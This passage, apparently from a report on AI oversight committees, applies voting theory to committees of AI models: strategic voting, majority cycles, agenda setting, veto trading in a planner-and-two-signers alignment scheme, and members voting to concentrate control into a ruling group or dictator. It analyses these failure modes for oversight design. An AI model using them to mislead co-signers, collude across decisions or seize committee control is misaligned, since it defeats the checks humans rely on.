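The comparison also depends on the value of a second choice. If a first choice is worth 1, a last choice 0 and a second choice s, Approve scores 3, Escalate 2 + 5s and Block 2 + 2s. Escalate beats Approve if s is more than 0.2, but Block beats Approve only if s is more than 0.5. Approve and Block tie in the table because s is set to 0.5 there. The right value of s cannot be determined from the ballots, which record the order of a member's preferences but not their strength.

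Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, studied plurality voting with any values of this kind, as long as they are the same for every voter. They found that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of voters, unless a second choice is worth no more than a last choice. For n voters and m options, with n greater than 2m, the largest possible loss is at least

(u₂ − uₘ)(n/m − 2)

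where u₂ is the value of a voter's second choice and uₘ the value of its last.

A small case of their construction has eight voters. Three rank the options a, c, b, three rank them b, a, c, and two rank them c, b, a. The sincere vote is three for a, three for b and two for c, and a wins because ties go to a. One supporter of c then switches to b, which wins, and nobody can improve on that result. Five of the eight voters prefer b to a. But with two points for each voter's first choice, one for the second and none for the last, the winner's total falls from 9 to 8, because the three supporters of a now get their last choice, while the supporters of b had their second choice when a was winning. In larger groups of n voters with the same pattern, the loss is (n − 5)/3 points, or 99 points for 302 voters.

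### Does selfish voting help on average?

Kavner and Xia also studied the average case, assuming that each voter's ranking is random, independent of the others and equally likely to be any order. Social choice theorists call this assumption *impartial culture*. Under it, the members' total satisfaction is higher on average at equilibrium than after the sincere vote, even if someone hostile to the group chooses the order of moves. The average gain in total satisfaction does not shrink towards zero as the group grows, but if it stays constant, each voter's share gets smaller.

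The gain comes from votes with exactly two contenders. Supporters of the other options switch to whichever contender they prefer, so the one that would win a head-to-head vote wins. If the sincere count had put the wrong contender ahead, selfish voting corrects it. With n voters, the probability of such a close vote falls roughly as 1/√n, but the average gain when one occurs grows roughly as √n, so the two effects cancel out. Votes with three or more contenders can produce a worse outcome, but under impartial culture they are too rare in large groups to outweigh the gain.

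The seven-member committee has three contenders, because Escalate and Block would each win with one more vote. It can therefore settle on Block, even though Escalate is the Condorcet winner.

Kavner and Xia checked their result with simulations of 100 to 1,000 voters and four options, using 10 million random sets of preferences for each group size. The average gain was small, partly because in many cases no voter had a reason to change their vote.

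Impartial culture is a convenient but unrealistic assumption, especially for AI models that share training data and tend to agree. In *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024), the same researchers tried a different distribution of rankings over three options. Each voter has probability p of ranking them a, b, c and probability p of ranking them b, c, a. Otherwise, the voter ranks c first and is equally likely to put a or b second. Because p is between 1/3 and 1/2, a and b are usually the two contenders, and the supporters of c decide between them.

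For large groups with an odd number of voters, selfish voting again raises the average total. For large groups with an even number, it does so only if p is below 0.4, which means that more than a fifth of voters favour c. Above 0.4 it lowers the average total, and at exactly 0.4 the effect fades as the group grows. The results differ because only an even group can split equally between a and b. The tie-break then picks a, but b tends to be better for the group, since a's supporters rank b second while b's supporters rank a last.

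The gain also vanishes if one option is clearly the most popular first choice. The chance of a close vote is then so small that the average effect shrinks exponentially as the group grows. These results all concern large groups, so the designer of a seven-member committee cannot use them to predict a gain or a loss. Kavner and Xia describe earlier simulations and experiments with human voters as inconclusive about the effect on welfare.

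### Simulations with other voting rules

Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues (2017), in *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, simulated groups of ten voters choosing among four candidates. They tested six rules that do not award points by position, including the four in the table below. The other two were ranked pairs, which builds a ranking from the largest head-to-head majorities down, and a version of Copeland with a different tie-break.

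The voters followed one of five strategies. Under the first, they chose any best response, and under the second, they chose the best response that changed their ballot least. Under the third, they moved the candidate they wanted to win to the top of the ballot, and under the fourth, they also moved the current winner to the bottom. Under the fifth, they could only swap two neighbouring candidates.

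For each combination of rule, strategy and type of preference, Koolyk and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of preferences and ran each with 100 different orders of moves. Some rankings were completely random. Others were *single-peaked*, meaning the candidates lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from its favourite. The seven-member committee's preferences are single-peaked, with Escalate between Approve and Block.

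None of the six rules guarantees that voting will settle under any of the five strategies, but the simulations detected no cycles. Fewer than 6,000 runs out of millions reached the limit of 10,000 steps. About 78% of the sincere starting points were already stable, so the researchers judged the effect of repeated voting on the rest. They checked whether the sincere winner still won and how the winner's Borda points, counted from the voters' true rankings, changed.

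| Rule | How it picks a winner | Change in the winner's Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Single transferable vote (STV) | Eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, until one is left | Clear improvement |
| Bucklin | Counts first choices, then adds second and lower choices until an option has a majority | Slight improvement |
| Copeland | Compares each option's head-to-head wins and losses | Mostly unchanged |
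| Maximin | Elects the option whose weakest head-to-head result is best | Lower more often than not |

Copeland and maximin already elect the Condorcet winner from sincere ballots whenever there is one. That winner usually has a high Borda total, so strategic voting has less room to improve the outcome. STV can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, and strategic voting can then help, as it can in the seven-member committee. Escalate and Block tie there for the fewest first choices. If the committee's usual tie-break keeps Block in, Escalate drops out and Block wins 4 to 3. An Approve supporter can prevent this by ranking Escalate first. Approve then drops out instead, Escalate beats Block 5 to 2, and the winner's Borda total rises from 6 points to 9.

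The choice of strategy had little effect on the quality of the winner but a large effect on how quickly the votes settled. Voters who kept their changes as small as possible usually took longer to settle and reached more distinct equilibria. Meir and colleagues note that most simulations showing a benefit from iterative voting assume particular strategies like these. A committee of language models may behave differently.

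### Can anyone predict where a committee will settle?

In general, predicting the final ballots is computationally hard. *Analysis of Equilibria in Iterative Voting Schemes* (Rabinovich, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2015) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a plurality vote that starts from given sincere ballots can reach a given set of final ballots through best responses. A proposed sequence of moves is quick to check because it has at most mn steps, but no known method finds such a sequence quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

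The difficulty comes from moves that depend on earlier ones. A member might vote for its third choice only after other members' votes have left its second choice unable to win. Rabinovich and colleagues use this dependence to encode the hitting set problem, a standard hard problem of finding a small group of elements that includes at least one from each of several sets. Their proof needs the numbers of options and voters to grow.

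A committee of seven with three options has only 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of ballots, so a program could trace every path through them in moments. An auditor who knew the members' true rankings could list both possible endings, but would still need to know who moves first to predict which one occurs. A large committee choosing among dozens of repair plans could be much harder to audit.

The theorem concerns the complete set of final ballots, and predicting only the winner can be easier. If the sincere vote leaves exactly two contenders, a head-to-head count identifies the winner. Rabinovich and colleagues also found that all reachable equilibria become easy to compute if members slightly prefer to vote sincerely when their ballots make no difference. But that preference can also leave a committee with no equilibrium, as in the earlier two-member cycle.

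### Whose satisfaction should count?

All these measures of quality reflect only how satisfied the voters are, which is a more basic problem for oversight. Voter satisfaction makes sense as a measure when friends choose a restaurant, because they are the ones who will eat there. But an oversight committee decides on behalf of users, data owners and anyone else the action might harm, and these people do not vote.

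Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people outside the committee, each of whom ranks Block first, Escalate second and Approve last. On the same scale of 2, 1 and 0 points, Block gets 2,000 points from them and Escalate gets 1,000. The committee's preference for Escalate, by 9 points to 6, hardly matters in comparison.

The members' total also depends on how many copies of each model the designer runs. If the designer added four more members with the Approve supporters' ranking, Approve would score 14 points, Escalate 13 and Block 6. Approve would then be the best outcome for the members, although nothing would have changed for anyone affected by the action.

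The members' preferences could stand in for those of outsiders. For example, a designer might instruct one member to protect users' privacy, another to prevent data loss and a third to avoid delays. The members' total would then give some indication of outsiders' welfare only if each member represented its group accurately and the number of members representing each group reflected how much that group had at stake. The theorems and simulations take the members' rankings as given, so they cannot test either condition.

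If the members' rankings poorly reflect outsiders' interests, an outcome that satisfies the members more can be worse for everyone else. In the earlier example of the hospital's only copy of its records, a hurried human approves whatever the committee escalates, so the path to Escalate loses the records even though it gains the members three points. The path to Block would save the records, with no gain to the members.

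## Can a series of votes on new proposals come to rest?

A series of binding votes may never come to rest, even if every member votes sincerely and keeps the same preferences. Under majority rule, it does come to rest if the members' preferences lie along a single line. Requiring more than a bare majority can help in other cases. If every member must consent to a change, the votes always come to rest, but possibly at a policy that most members dislike.

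An oversight committee makes a series of binding decisions when it sets standing policies, such as how to handle every command that deletes files. Each policy is the status quo until a later proposal replaces it. We assume for now that members are sincere and myopic, so each supports any proposal it prefers to the status quo.

### Majority cycles

Suppose a committee of three sets the policy for risky commands. It can log them, run them in a sandbox, or send them to a human.

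| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log | Sandbox | Human |
| 2 | Sandbox | Human | Log |
| 3 | Human | Log | Sandbox |

If logging is the status quo, members 2 and 3 vote to replace it with human review. Members 1 and 2 then replace human review with the sandbox, and members 1 and 3 replace the sandbox with logging. This cycle can repeat for as long as members keep making proposals. Voting theorists call it a majority cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, because each policy loses to another by 2 to 1.

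Nobody in this cycle misreports a preference or moves at the same time as anyone else, so the remedies for cycles in iterative voting don't help. A deadline would end the voting, but the result would then depend on which proposal came last.

Cycles are unavoidable when a committee divides a fixed amount of something that every member wants. Suppose human reviewers have 100 hours a week for the committee's cases. Each member is responsible for one type of risk and wants as many of those hours as possible for it.

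| Status quo | Proposal | Members who gain and vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (0, 60, 40) | 2 and 3 |
| (0, 60, 40) | (50, 0, 50) | 1 and 3 |
| (50, 0, 50) | (10, 30, 60) | 2 and 3 |
| (10, 30, 60) | (50, 50, 0) | 1 and 2 |

Every division of the hours loses to some other division. Whatever the status quo, someone can propose taking all the hours from one member who has some and sharing them between the other two, who will both vote in favour. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0).

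### How far can an agenda setter lead the committee?

Many policies have more than one setting. A committee might decide both what share of commands a human reviews and how many days to keep the logs, so each policy is a point on a plane. Suppose each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that majority cycles then almost always extend over the whole plane.

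According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other if policies vary along at least two dimensions and, as is almost always the case, every policy loses to some other policy. The agenda setter can take the committee along this chain if members vote sincerely, the agenda setter knows all their preferences, and nothing limits the number or size of its proposals. Members' preferences may be easier to learn in an AI committee than in a parliament, because the agenda setter might be able to query copies of the members beforehand.

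The chain can be built by reflecting the status quo across the line through two members' ideal points. Both members are exactly as far from the mirror image as from the status quo, so they vote for a policy just short of the mirror image, which is slightly closer to both. Repeating this with different pairs can move the policy further and further out.

In the table below, three members' ideal points form an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from its centre. The committee starts at the centre, and each proposal stops just short of a mirror image. The distances are rounded.

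| Vote | Supporters | Distance from centre | Distance from members 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| First | 2 and 3 | 2.0 | 4.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Second | 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 4.0, 5.3, 2.0 |
| Third | 1 and 2 | 5.3 | 4.0, 5.3, 7.2 |
| Fourth | 2 and 3 | 6.9 | 8.7, 5.3, 7.2 |

Each vote gives two members a tiny gain and the third a large loss. After three votes, all the members are at least twice as far from the policy as they were at the start. They would vote unanimously to return to the centre, but the agenda setter does not have to put that option to a vote.

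McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the theorem to a much wider range of preferences. It holds whenever members' preferences are continuous and no two members have the same preferences over any small region. McKelvey noted that agendas can then reach almost any policy, including ones that are worse for everybody than some alternative.

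Agenda setters have less power in practice than the theorem suggests. Feld and colleagues measure this power with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, the yolk has a radius of zero and that point is unbeaten. Otherwise, a single vote can move the policy away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the triangle the radius is 1, so one vote can add no more than 2 units to the policy's distance from the centre. Moving inwards is much easier, since one or two votes can take the committee to any point closer to the centre than the status quo.

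How far policy can move outwards also depends on the voting procedure. In Anglo-American parliaments, the status quo normally enters the last vote, so the final policy must beat it directly and can lie at most two yolk radii further from the centre. If the agenda setter has to announce all the proposals in advance and members take the later votes into account, the limit is four radii. A cap on the size of each change has little effect near the centre but greatly limits outward movement further away. With a yolk of radius 1 and a cap of 6 units, one vote can move a policy outwards by up to 2 units if it starts 2 units from the centre, but by only 0.2 if it starts 30 units away.

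### Preferences along a line

Votes on a single setting can come to rest because the median member is decisive. Suppose three members want a human to review 5%, 20% and 60% of commands, and each always prefers the figure closer to their ideal. Then 20% beats every higher figure with the votes of the first two members and every lower figure with the votes of the last two. No change can pass without the middle member's vote, so each successful proposal brings the policy closer to 20%. Once somebody proposes 20%, it passes and no later proposal can replace it.

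The seven-member committee's preferences also lie along a line, and its median member supports Escalate. Suppose its standing policy is to approve a certain type of command. A majority would vote to block these commands instead, and a larger majority would then vote to escalate them. After that, no change could pass, because Escalate is the Condorcet winner. By contrast, the same members may settle on Block when they revise their plurality ballots on a single case.

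### Requiring a larger majority

A higher threshold can also stop a cycle. Suppose a change needs *d* votes from a committee of *n*, and the committee goes round a cycle of *k* policies. The *k* changes need at least *kd* votes in total. No member can support all of them, because its own ranking would then go round in a circle, so each member casts at most *k* − 1 votes for them. A cycle is therefore possible only if

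kd ≤ (k − 1)n

With three policies, requiring more than two thirds of the votes rules out every cycle. A threshold of exactly two thirds still allows cycles, because two of the three members support each change in the cycle of logging, human review and sandbox.

A committee of seven choosing among three policies must require at least five votes for any change to rule out cycles. With seven policies, a cycle can occur even if every change needs six votes. This happens, for example, when all members rank the policies in the same circular order but each starts at a different place. Each policy then loses to the one before it in the circle, six votes to one.

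Greenberg's *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (1979) proves that a similar threshold applies to settings that vary continuously. With *m* settings, a policy that no proposal can defeat is certain to exist if and only if a change needs more than *m*/(*m* + 1) of the votes. The theorem assumes that the settings have limits and that no member likes a mixture of two policies less than the worse of the two. For a committee of seven, the threshold is four votes with one setting, five with two, six with three to five, and all seven with six or more.

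Greenberg's theorem guarantees that a stable policy exists, but the committee could still cycle among other policies and never reach it. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) reports that cycles are possible under any requirement short of unanimity if preferences can take any form, but that a 64% majority requirement eliminates all cycles if attitudes are similar enough. This similarity condition restricts both individual preferences and how they are distributed across voters, so a 64% threshold alone does not guarantee that the votes will settle.

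A higher threshold also makes bad policies harder to replace. If the seven-member committee needed five votes for a change, it could still move from Block to Escalate, but it could no longer leave Approve, because both alternatives beat Approve by only 4 to 3.

### Do members who look ahead avoid the cycle?

A member may reject an attractive proposal because of what could follow it. In the three-policy cycle, member 3 prefers human review to logging. But if human review passes, members 1 and 2 could replace it with the sandbox, which member 3 likes least. A cautious member 3 would therefore reject human review. The same reasoning applies when the current policy is human review or the sandbox, because one of the two members who would gain from replacing it has reason to refuse. So all three policies are stable, and the committee keeps whichever it started with.

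Pongou and Tondji analysed a procedure in which members can amend a proposal before adopting it (*Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, 2020). They looked for the smallest majority that guarantees a stable policy and makes every stable policy efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone. With three options, a simple majority is enough, compared with two thirds when the committee votes once between a proposal and the status quo. If members are never indifferent between options, a simple majority is enough for any number of options. These results require fully rational members, which is a demanding assumption for language models.

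*The Condorcet Paradox Revisited* also finds that foresight can produce agreement. In its model, three members with cyclic preferences bargain over three options, and a randomly chosen member makes each proposal. They reach an agreement in finite expected time if the strengths of their preferences meet a certain condition. This result covers only reaching an agreement, but a committee that can reopen its decisions also needs the agreement to last.

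In other models, members can propose a change in every period, and the last decision stays in force until they replace it. Kalandrakis (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in the dynamic one-dimensional bargaining model*, examines a version of a model David Baron introduced in 1996. Three members have ideal policies of −1, 0 and 1. In each period, one member, chosen at random, makes a proposal, which needs two votes to pass. Members care about the policy in every period but give less weight to later periods.

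The policy eventually settles at 0, the median member's ideal. Once the median member proposes, its ideal passes and stays in force for good. Each member has a one in three chance of proposing in each period, so this takes three periods on average.

Members may act strategically before policy settles at the median member's ideal. In one equilibrium, the member at −1 aims for a more moderate policy, which is −0.4 if it values each period at 90% of the one before. A policy closer to the middle gives the median member less reason to accept a change, so the member on the other side can't move policy as far back toward its own ideal. Kalandrakis also found an equilibrium in which policies outside the range from −1 to 1 can pass for a while, although every member would prefer some policy within that range. Policy still eventually settles at the median member's ideal.

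The result is very different when members divide a fixed sum. *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis, 2004) studies three members who divide a new dollar in every period. The proposer is again chosen at random, and if the proposal fails, the previous division applies again. Each member cares only about its own share. An earlier version, *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001), describes an equilibrium in which the proposer eventually takes the whole dollar in every period.

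Suppose the committee's 100 review hours are divided (50, 50, 0), and member 1 proposes (100, 0, 0). Member 3 gets nothing either way, but votes in favour so that it can take all the hours later. If the proposal passes, members 2 and 3 both have nothing, so whichever of them proposes next can take all the hours with the other's support. If the proposal fails and member 3 proposes next, member 3 will have to offer hours to one of the others to win a second vote.

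From any starting point, the committee settles into a lottery over decisions within two and a half periods on average. In each period, a member drawn at random gets all the hours, so the same division applies twice running with a probability of one third. Over many weeks each member gets a third of the hours, as it would under an equal split, but in any given week two of the three risks get no human review. In the model, the lottery and the equal split are equally good because a member values its hundredth hour as much as its first. For oversight, a regular share of reviewers' time is probably worth much more than occasionally getting all of it.

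Looking ahead does not prevent this outcome. Kalandrakis found the same long-run distribution of decisions whether members look ahead or care only about the present. Having more members does not prevent the outcome either. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* shows an equilibrium in which the proposer takes everything from the third period on, whatever the starting division and each member's chance of proposing.

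All these models keep the members' preferences fixed. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) studies bargaining in which preferences change over time and each agreement becomes the next status quo. It finds that members disagree more often than they would if the status quo did not depend on their past decisions, and that under some conditions they stop agreeing at all. This inertia is inefficient and comes from the fear of being unable to undo a decision. Suppose two members must both consent to any change, and an incident makes both want to suspend a tool for a week. The more permissive member may refuse if it expects the cautious one to veto lifting the suspension later.

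### Unanimous consent

If every member has a veto, votes among myopic members cannot cycle. Each change makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so the committee can never return to a policy it has left. If the number of policies is finite, the changes must eventually stop.

A series of votes may stop immediately if any change requires unanimous consent. In the seven-member committee, each of the three decisions is some member's first choice, so at least one member will always block a change to the status quo. Whichever decision is the status quo therefore stays in force forever, even if it is Approve, which four members like least.

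A committee of this kind can look from outside like a single agent with gaps in its preferences, which for some pairs of options keeps whichever it already has. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, recalls Wentworth's earlier argument that if such an agent never trades in a circle, a committee of subagents, each with a complete ranking and a veto, can reproduce its behaviour.

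Each subagent in the committee has a ranking that agrees with every preference the agent has. If the agent prefers B to A, all the subagents do too, so they approve a move from A to B. If the agent has no preference between A and C, one subagent ranks A higher and vetoes a move from A to C, while another ranks C higher and vetoes a move from C to A. The agent's final choice can therefore depend on the order in which it received its offers. If its preferences depend on how it reached an option, the same option reached in two ways counts as two separate options.

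Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the committee with two people who must agree on a pizza. They score three of the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they accept a switch from mushroom to pepperoni. But David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni, and John vetoes the reverse. If they start with plain cheese, which both like least, they will keep whichever of pepperoni and anchovy they are offered first.

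The later essay argues that this arrangement is unstable if the subagents can make binding agreements. John could agree not to veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David could agree not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Giving up these vetoes raises the average value of the result from 1.5 to 2 for John and from 2 to 2.5 for David.

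The deal has to change if one offer is more likely than the other. If the offer of pepperoni is three times as likely as the offer of anchovy, David loses by always giving up his veto. Both still gain if he gives it up with probability one third, because they then end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, while the chance of anchovy stays the same. After such agreements, the pair acts like one agent with a complete ranking and no longer gets stuck because of the order of the offers.

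Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a fully rigorous proof. Its simplest form assumes that the subagents think about the future when they sign the agreement but not when they consider each trade. The argument also requires that they share the same expectations about future offers and that the bargaining does not break down. Still, a designer who relies on vetoes to keep a committee cautious should consider whether its members could trade those vetoes away.

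### A planner and two opposed agents

One proposal in AI alignment research uses unanimous consent to stop a system from pursuing a goal too forcefully. A planner suggests a plan, which goes ahead only if two agents with opposite goals both sign it. Suppose the target is to cut a data centre's electricity use by 10% this month. One agent, the supporter, wants the plan to reach the target, and the other, the opponent, wants it to miss. The planner wants any plan to go ahead. The designer chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, *w* and *n*, that enter into their payoffs.

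| Outcome | Planner | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan goes ahead | 0 | w | 1 − n |
| A plan goes ahead and reaches the target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A plan goes ahead and misses the target | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the plan reaches the target. The supporter's expected payoff from signing is *p*, so it signs if *p* is greater than *w*. The opponent's expected payoff is 1 − *p*, so it signs if 1 − *p* is greater than 1 − *n*, which means that *p* must be less than *n*. Both sign only if

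w < p < n

If *w* is 0.6 and *n* is 0.9, the committee accepts a plan with a 75% chance of success but rejects plans with a 50% or 99% chance. If *w* is at least *n*, it rejects every plan. The committee has an upper limit because the plans most certain to succeed may be extreme ones, such as cutting the power to the whole building.

The band limits a plan's probability of success but not its means. The planner could propose a plan that cuts the power with 80% probability and otherwise does nothing. If cutting the power always reaches the target and doing nothing never does, this plan has an 80% chance of success and falls within the band. The payoffs give none of the three agents a reason to object to the damage.

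The construction also depends on honest and accurate estimates. The supporter and the opponent each act on their own estimate of *p*, so a plan with a 99% chance of success will pass if the opponent believes the chance is 85%. The planner gains whenever a plan goes ahead, so it has a reason to mislead both of them. They need to estimate the probability themselves or check the planner's figures.

Bargaining is a further difficulty. Compared with doing nothing, the supporter gains *p* − *w* from a plan and the opponent gains *n* − *p*. These gains always add up to *n* − *w*, so raising *p* helps the supporter exactly as much as it hurts the opponent. If the planner can keep making new proposals, either the supporter or the opponent may veto an acceptable plan, hoping for a better one. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer would avoid this.

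The two signers could also make a deal across several plans, much as John and David do. Suppose one plan has a 99% chance of reaching its target and another has a 55% chance. If the signers judge each plan separately, the opponent vetoes the first and the supporter vetoes the second. If they agree to sign both, the supporter gains 0.39 from the first and loses 0.05 on the second, while the opponent loses 0.09 on the first and gains 0.35 from the second. Both gain overall, and the first plan goes ahead even though the upper limit should have blocked it.

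## What happens when the committee can vote on its own rules and members?

A committee that can vote on its own rules and members may hand control to a few members, or even one, without anyone breaking a rule. In a simple model, a five-member committee under majority rule chooses to let three of its members decide alone. Whether control then passes to a single member depends on how members vote when a change makes no difference to them. Members who look ahead may refuse to expel anyone for fear of being next, but the same fear can make them reject useful reforms.

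Votes on rules are riskier than votes on policies because they change who decides the next vote. If a committee adopts a bad policy for deleting files, the same members can replace it a week later. But if it adopts a rule under which member 1 decides everything, the others can no longer vote that rule out, and member 1 has no reason to. This is called lock-in. People outside the committee may still be able to reverse it, for example by restoring an old configuration file.

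A voting rule is *self-maintaining* if a committee that uses it to vote on whether to replace it always decides to keep it. Such a rule stays in place for as long as the members' preferences and expectations stay the same.

### A model of votes on the voting rule

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies which rules maintain themselves. It is mainly about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that vote with tokens and run their rules as computer programs, but its model fits any committee that can only approve or refuse a request, not escalate it.

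Each member expects a stream of future requests and has a preference on each one. Its utility from a voting rule is the probability that the committee's decision matches its own preference. When someone proposes a new rule, each member votes for whichever of the two rules gives it the higher utility, and the committee uses the current rule to decide between them. Members are myopic, so they ignore what the new rule might lead to.

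A member may vote to increase its own power without wanting power for its own sake. For example, a member instructed to protect users' privacy will vote for any rule that makes the committee protect privacy more often, and a rule that gives this member more weight usually does.

Most of the results concern *simple games*, which are voting rules where an extra vote in favour never turns an approval into a refusal and the committee always follows a unanimous vote. Apart from rules that always give the same answer, these are exactly the rules under which no member can gain by misreporting its preference on a request. Control can therefore become concentrated even if every member votes sincerely.

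### From five members to one

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. Each member is equally likely to want a request approved or refused, independently of the others. A member gets its way if at least two of the other four agree with it, which has a probability of 11/16, or 0.6875.

Now someone proposes that members 1, 2 and 3 decide by majority among themselves. Each of them would then get their way with probability 0.75, because they would need only one of the other two to agree. Members 4 and 5 would get their way half the time, by chance. Members 1, 2 and 3 vote for the change, and it passes with three of the five votes.

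| Voting rule | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Members 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| Majority of members 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Either member 1 or member 2 may approve | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Member 1 decides | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The next proposal lets either member 1 or member 2 approve a request alone. Member 1 would then always get its way when it wants an approval, and half the time when it wants a refusal, so its utility would still be 0.75. The same is true of member 2, so both are indifferent, and if both happen to vote in favour, they outvote member 3. After that, member 1 can pass any proposal alone, including one that makes it a dictator. A dictator always gets its way, so it never prefers another rule.

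Gafni proves that dictatorship is the only simple game that maintains itself when preferences are independent, the odds are even, and indifferent members may vote either way. The proof also gives a path to dictatorship from every other simple game. It uses a group of two or more members whose votes are just enough to pass a proposal. For any two of these members, a suitable new rule lets two more coalitions win, one without the first member and one without the second. Each of the two gains from one coalition and loses equally from the other, so both are indifferent, while the rest of the group gains. The group can therefore pass the change.

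Each such step adds winning coalitions and removes none, so the steps must end. They end only when every winning coalition contains a member that could win alone, and that member can then make itself dictator. If any rule may come up for a vote at random and indifferent members toss a coin, the committee will eventually become a dictatorship, because some sequence of votes always leads to dictatorship and none leads away from it.

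Among rules that are not simple games, two more types keep themselves in place. A rule that rejects every proposal also rejects any proposal to replace it. A rule that always does the opposite of one member's vote survives because that member votes for every change, which the rule then rejects.

The results are also bleak when the odds are not even. If three members all lean towards approval or all lean towards refusal, some additional rules survive. But apart from rules that always give the same answer, Gafni finds none that gives the members a higher total utility than a dictatorship.

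Limiting the committee to weighted votes helps only a little. Suppose one member has five votes, the other four have one each, and approval requires more than five votes. The heavy member can veto any approval but needs one colleague's support to approve anything. This rule maintains itself even if indifferent members may vote either way. The heavy member gets its way 97% of the time and the others 53%, which is very close to a dictatorship.

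Real DAOs are often highly centralised. Gafni cites research on four large DAOs (Uniswap, Lido, Aave and Compound) in which the three or four largest token holders could decide almost every vote if they agreed. This is weak evidence for the model, because people can buy tokens but the model doesn't include vote trading.

### What if indifferent members keep the current rule?

The path from five members to one stops at three if indifferent members vote for the status quo. Once members 1, 2 and 3 are in control, any change needs two of their votes. Majority rule among the three already follows any two who agree on a request, and no rule can satisfy two who disagree. No other rule could therefore raise the sum of those two members' utilities, so a change that helps one of them must hurt the other.

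This argument doesn't depend on how likely each preference is, so the rule of three survives whatever the members jointly expect. Gafni proves that only two other kinds of simple game are as robust, dictatorship and *quasi-dictatorship*, in which one member has a veto and needs the support of at least one partner from a fixed list. The smallest quasi-dictatorship is a pair of members who must both agree before the committee approves anything, which gives each of them 0.75. Azrieli and Kim found the same class of weighted rules in 2016 using a rather different model.

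In practice, the first step of the path is more likely than the second. The step from five members to three does not depend on ties, because three members gain. The step from three to two requires two members to be exactly indifferent, since any change that helps one hurts the other. If either expects even a slight loss, it votes against the proposal and the change fails. A real committee is therefore more likely to shrink to a small ruling group than to a dictatorship.

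Members' expectations can also protect majority rule in the five-member committee. Suppose all five expect to vote only on one type of request, which two want to approve and three want to refuse, and they keep the current rule when indifferent. They are indifferent to any new rule that would also refuse these requests, and three of them vote against any rule that would approve the requests. Gafni shows that for every weighted voting rule, there is at least one shared belief under which it maintains itself, even if ties may go either way. The protection ends if members stop holding that belief.

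Members built from similar models will often want the same decision, so they have less to gain from changing the rule. If all five members agree on a fraction *q* of requests and have independent preferences on the rest, moving from five members to three raises the utility of each remaining member by 0.0625(1 − *q*). At 80% agreement the gain is only about one percentage point, but myopic members would still vote for the change.

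### Rules that treat all members alike

*Choosing How to Choose* (2004), an earlier paper by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, reached a much more encouraging conclusion. According to Gafni's summary, simple majority is the only stable rule in their model when the committee uses one rule both for ordinary decisions and for changing that rule.

Barberà and Jackson consider only *anonymous* rules, which depend on how many members vote in favour but not on which ones. Such a rule is a threshold number of votes. With five members, independent preferences and even odds, a member's utility depends on the threshold as follows.

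| Votes needed to approve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a member gets its way | 0.531 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.625 | 0.531 |

Every member prefers a threshold of three to any other, so even a committee that requires unanimity would vote to abandon it. Gafni compares this with the Treaty of Lisbon, in which European Union members moved many policy areas from unanimity to a qualified majority. Stricter thresholds can also last under other beliefs. For five members, each threshold of three or more maintains itself under at least one shared belief.

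Semih Koray reached the opposite conclusion in 2000. In his model, voters rank the options and then rank the voting rules by what each would elect. A stable rule must choose itself for every possible set of rankings, with some freedom in breaking ties. Koray also requires rules to follow unanimous votes and to be *neutral*, meaning they treat all options alike. With three or more options, only dictatorship meets all three conditions. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman extended the result to two options in 2025.

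The difference comes largely from the rules that each model allows. Anonymity forbids a proposal to give control to members 1, 2 and 3 by name, so a committee of five under majority rule never votes on the proposal that would end majority rule. Neutrality forbids any bias towards the status quo, so it excludes a rule that requires two particular members to agree, since that rule favours refusal. Gafni imposes neither condition, which is why members can vote out majority rule and control by a pair can last.

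Anonymity protects a majority only if the membership is fixed. Three of five members could vote to expel the other two and then decide by simple majority among themselves. Each of the three would again move from 0.6875 to 0.75, and the new rule would still treat all remaining members alike.

### Does it help if members want correct decisions?

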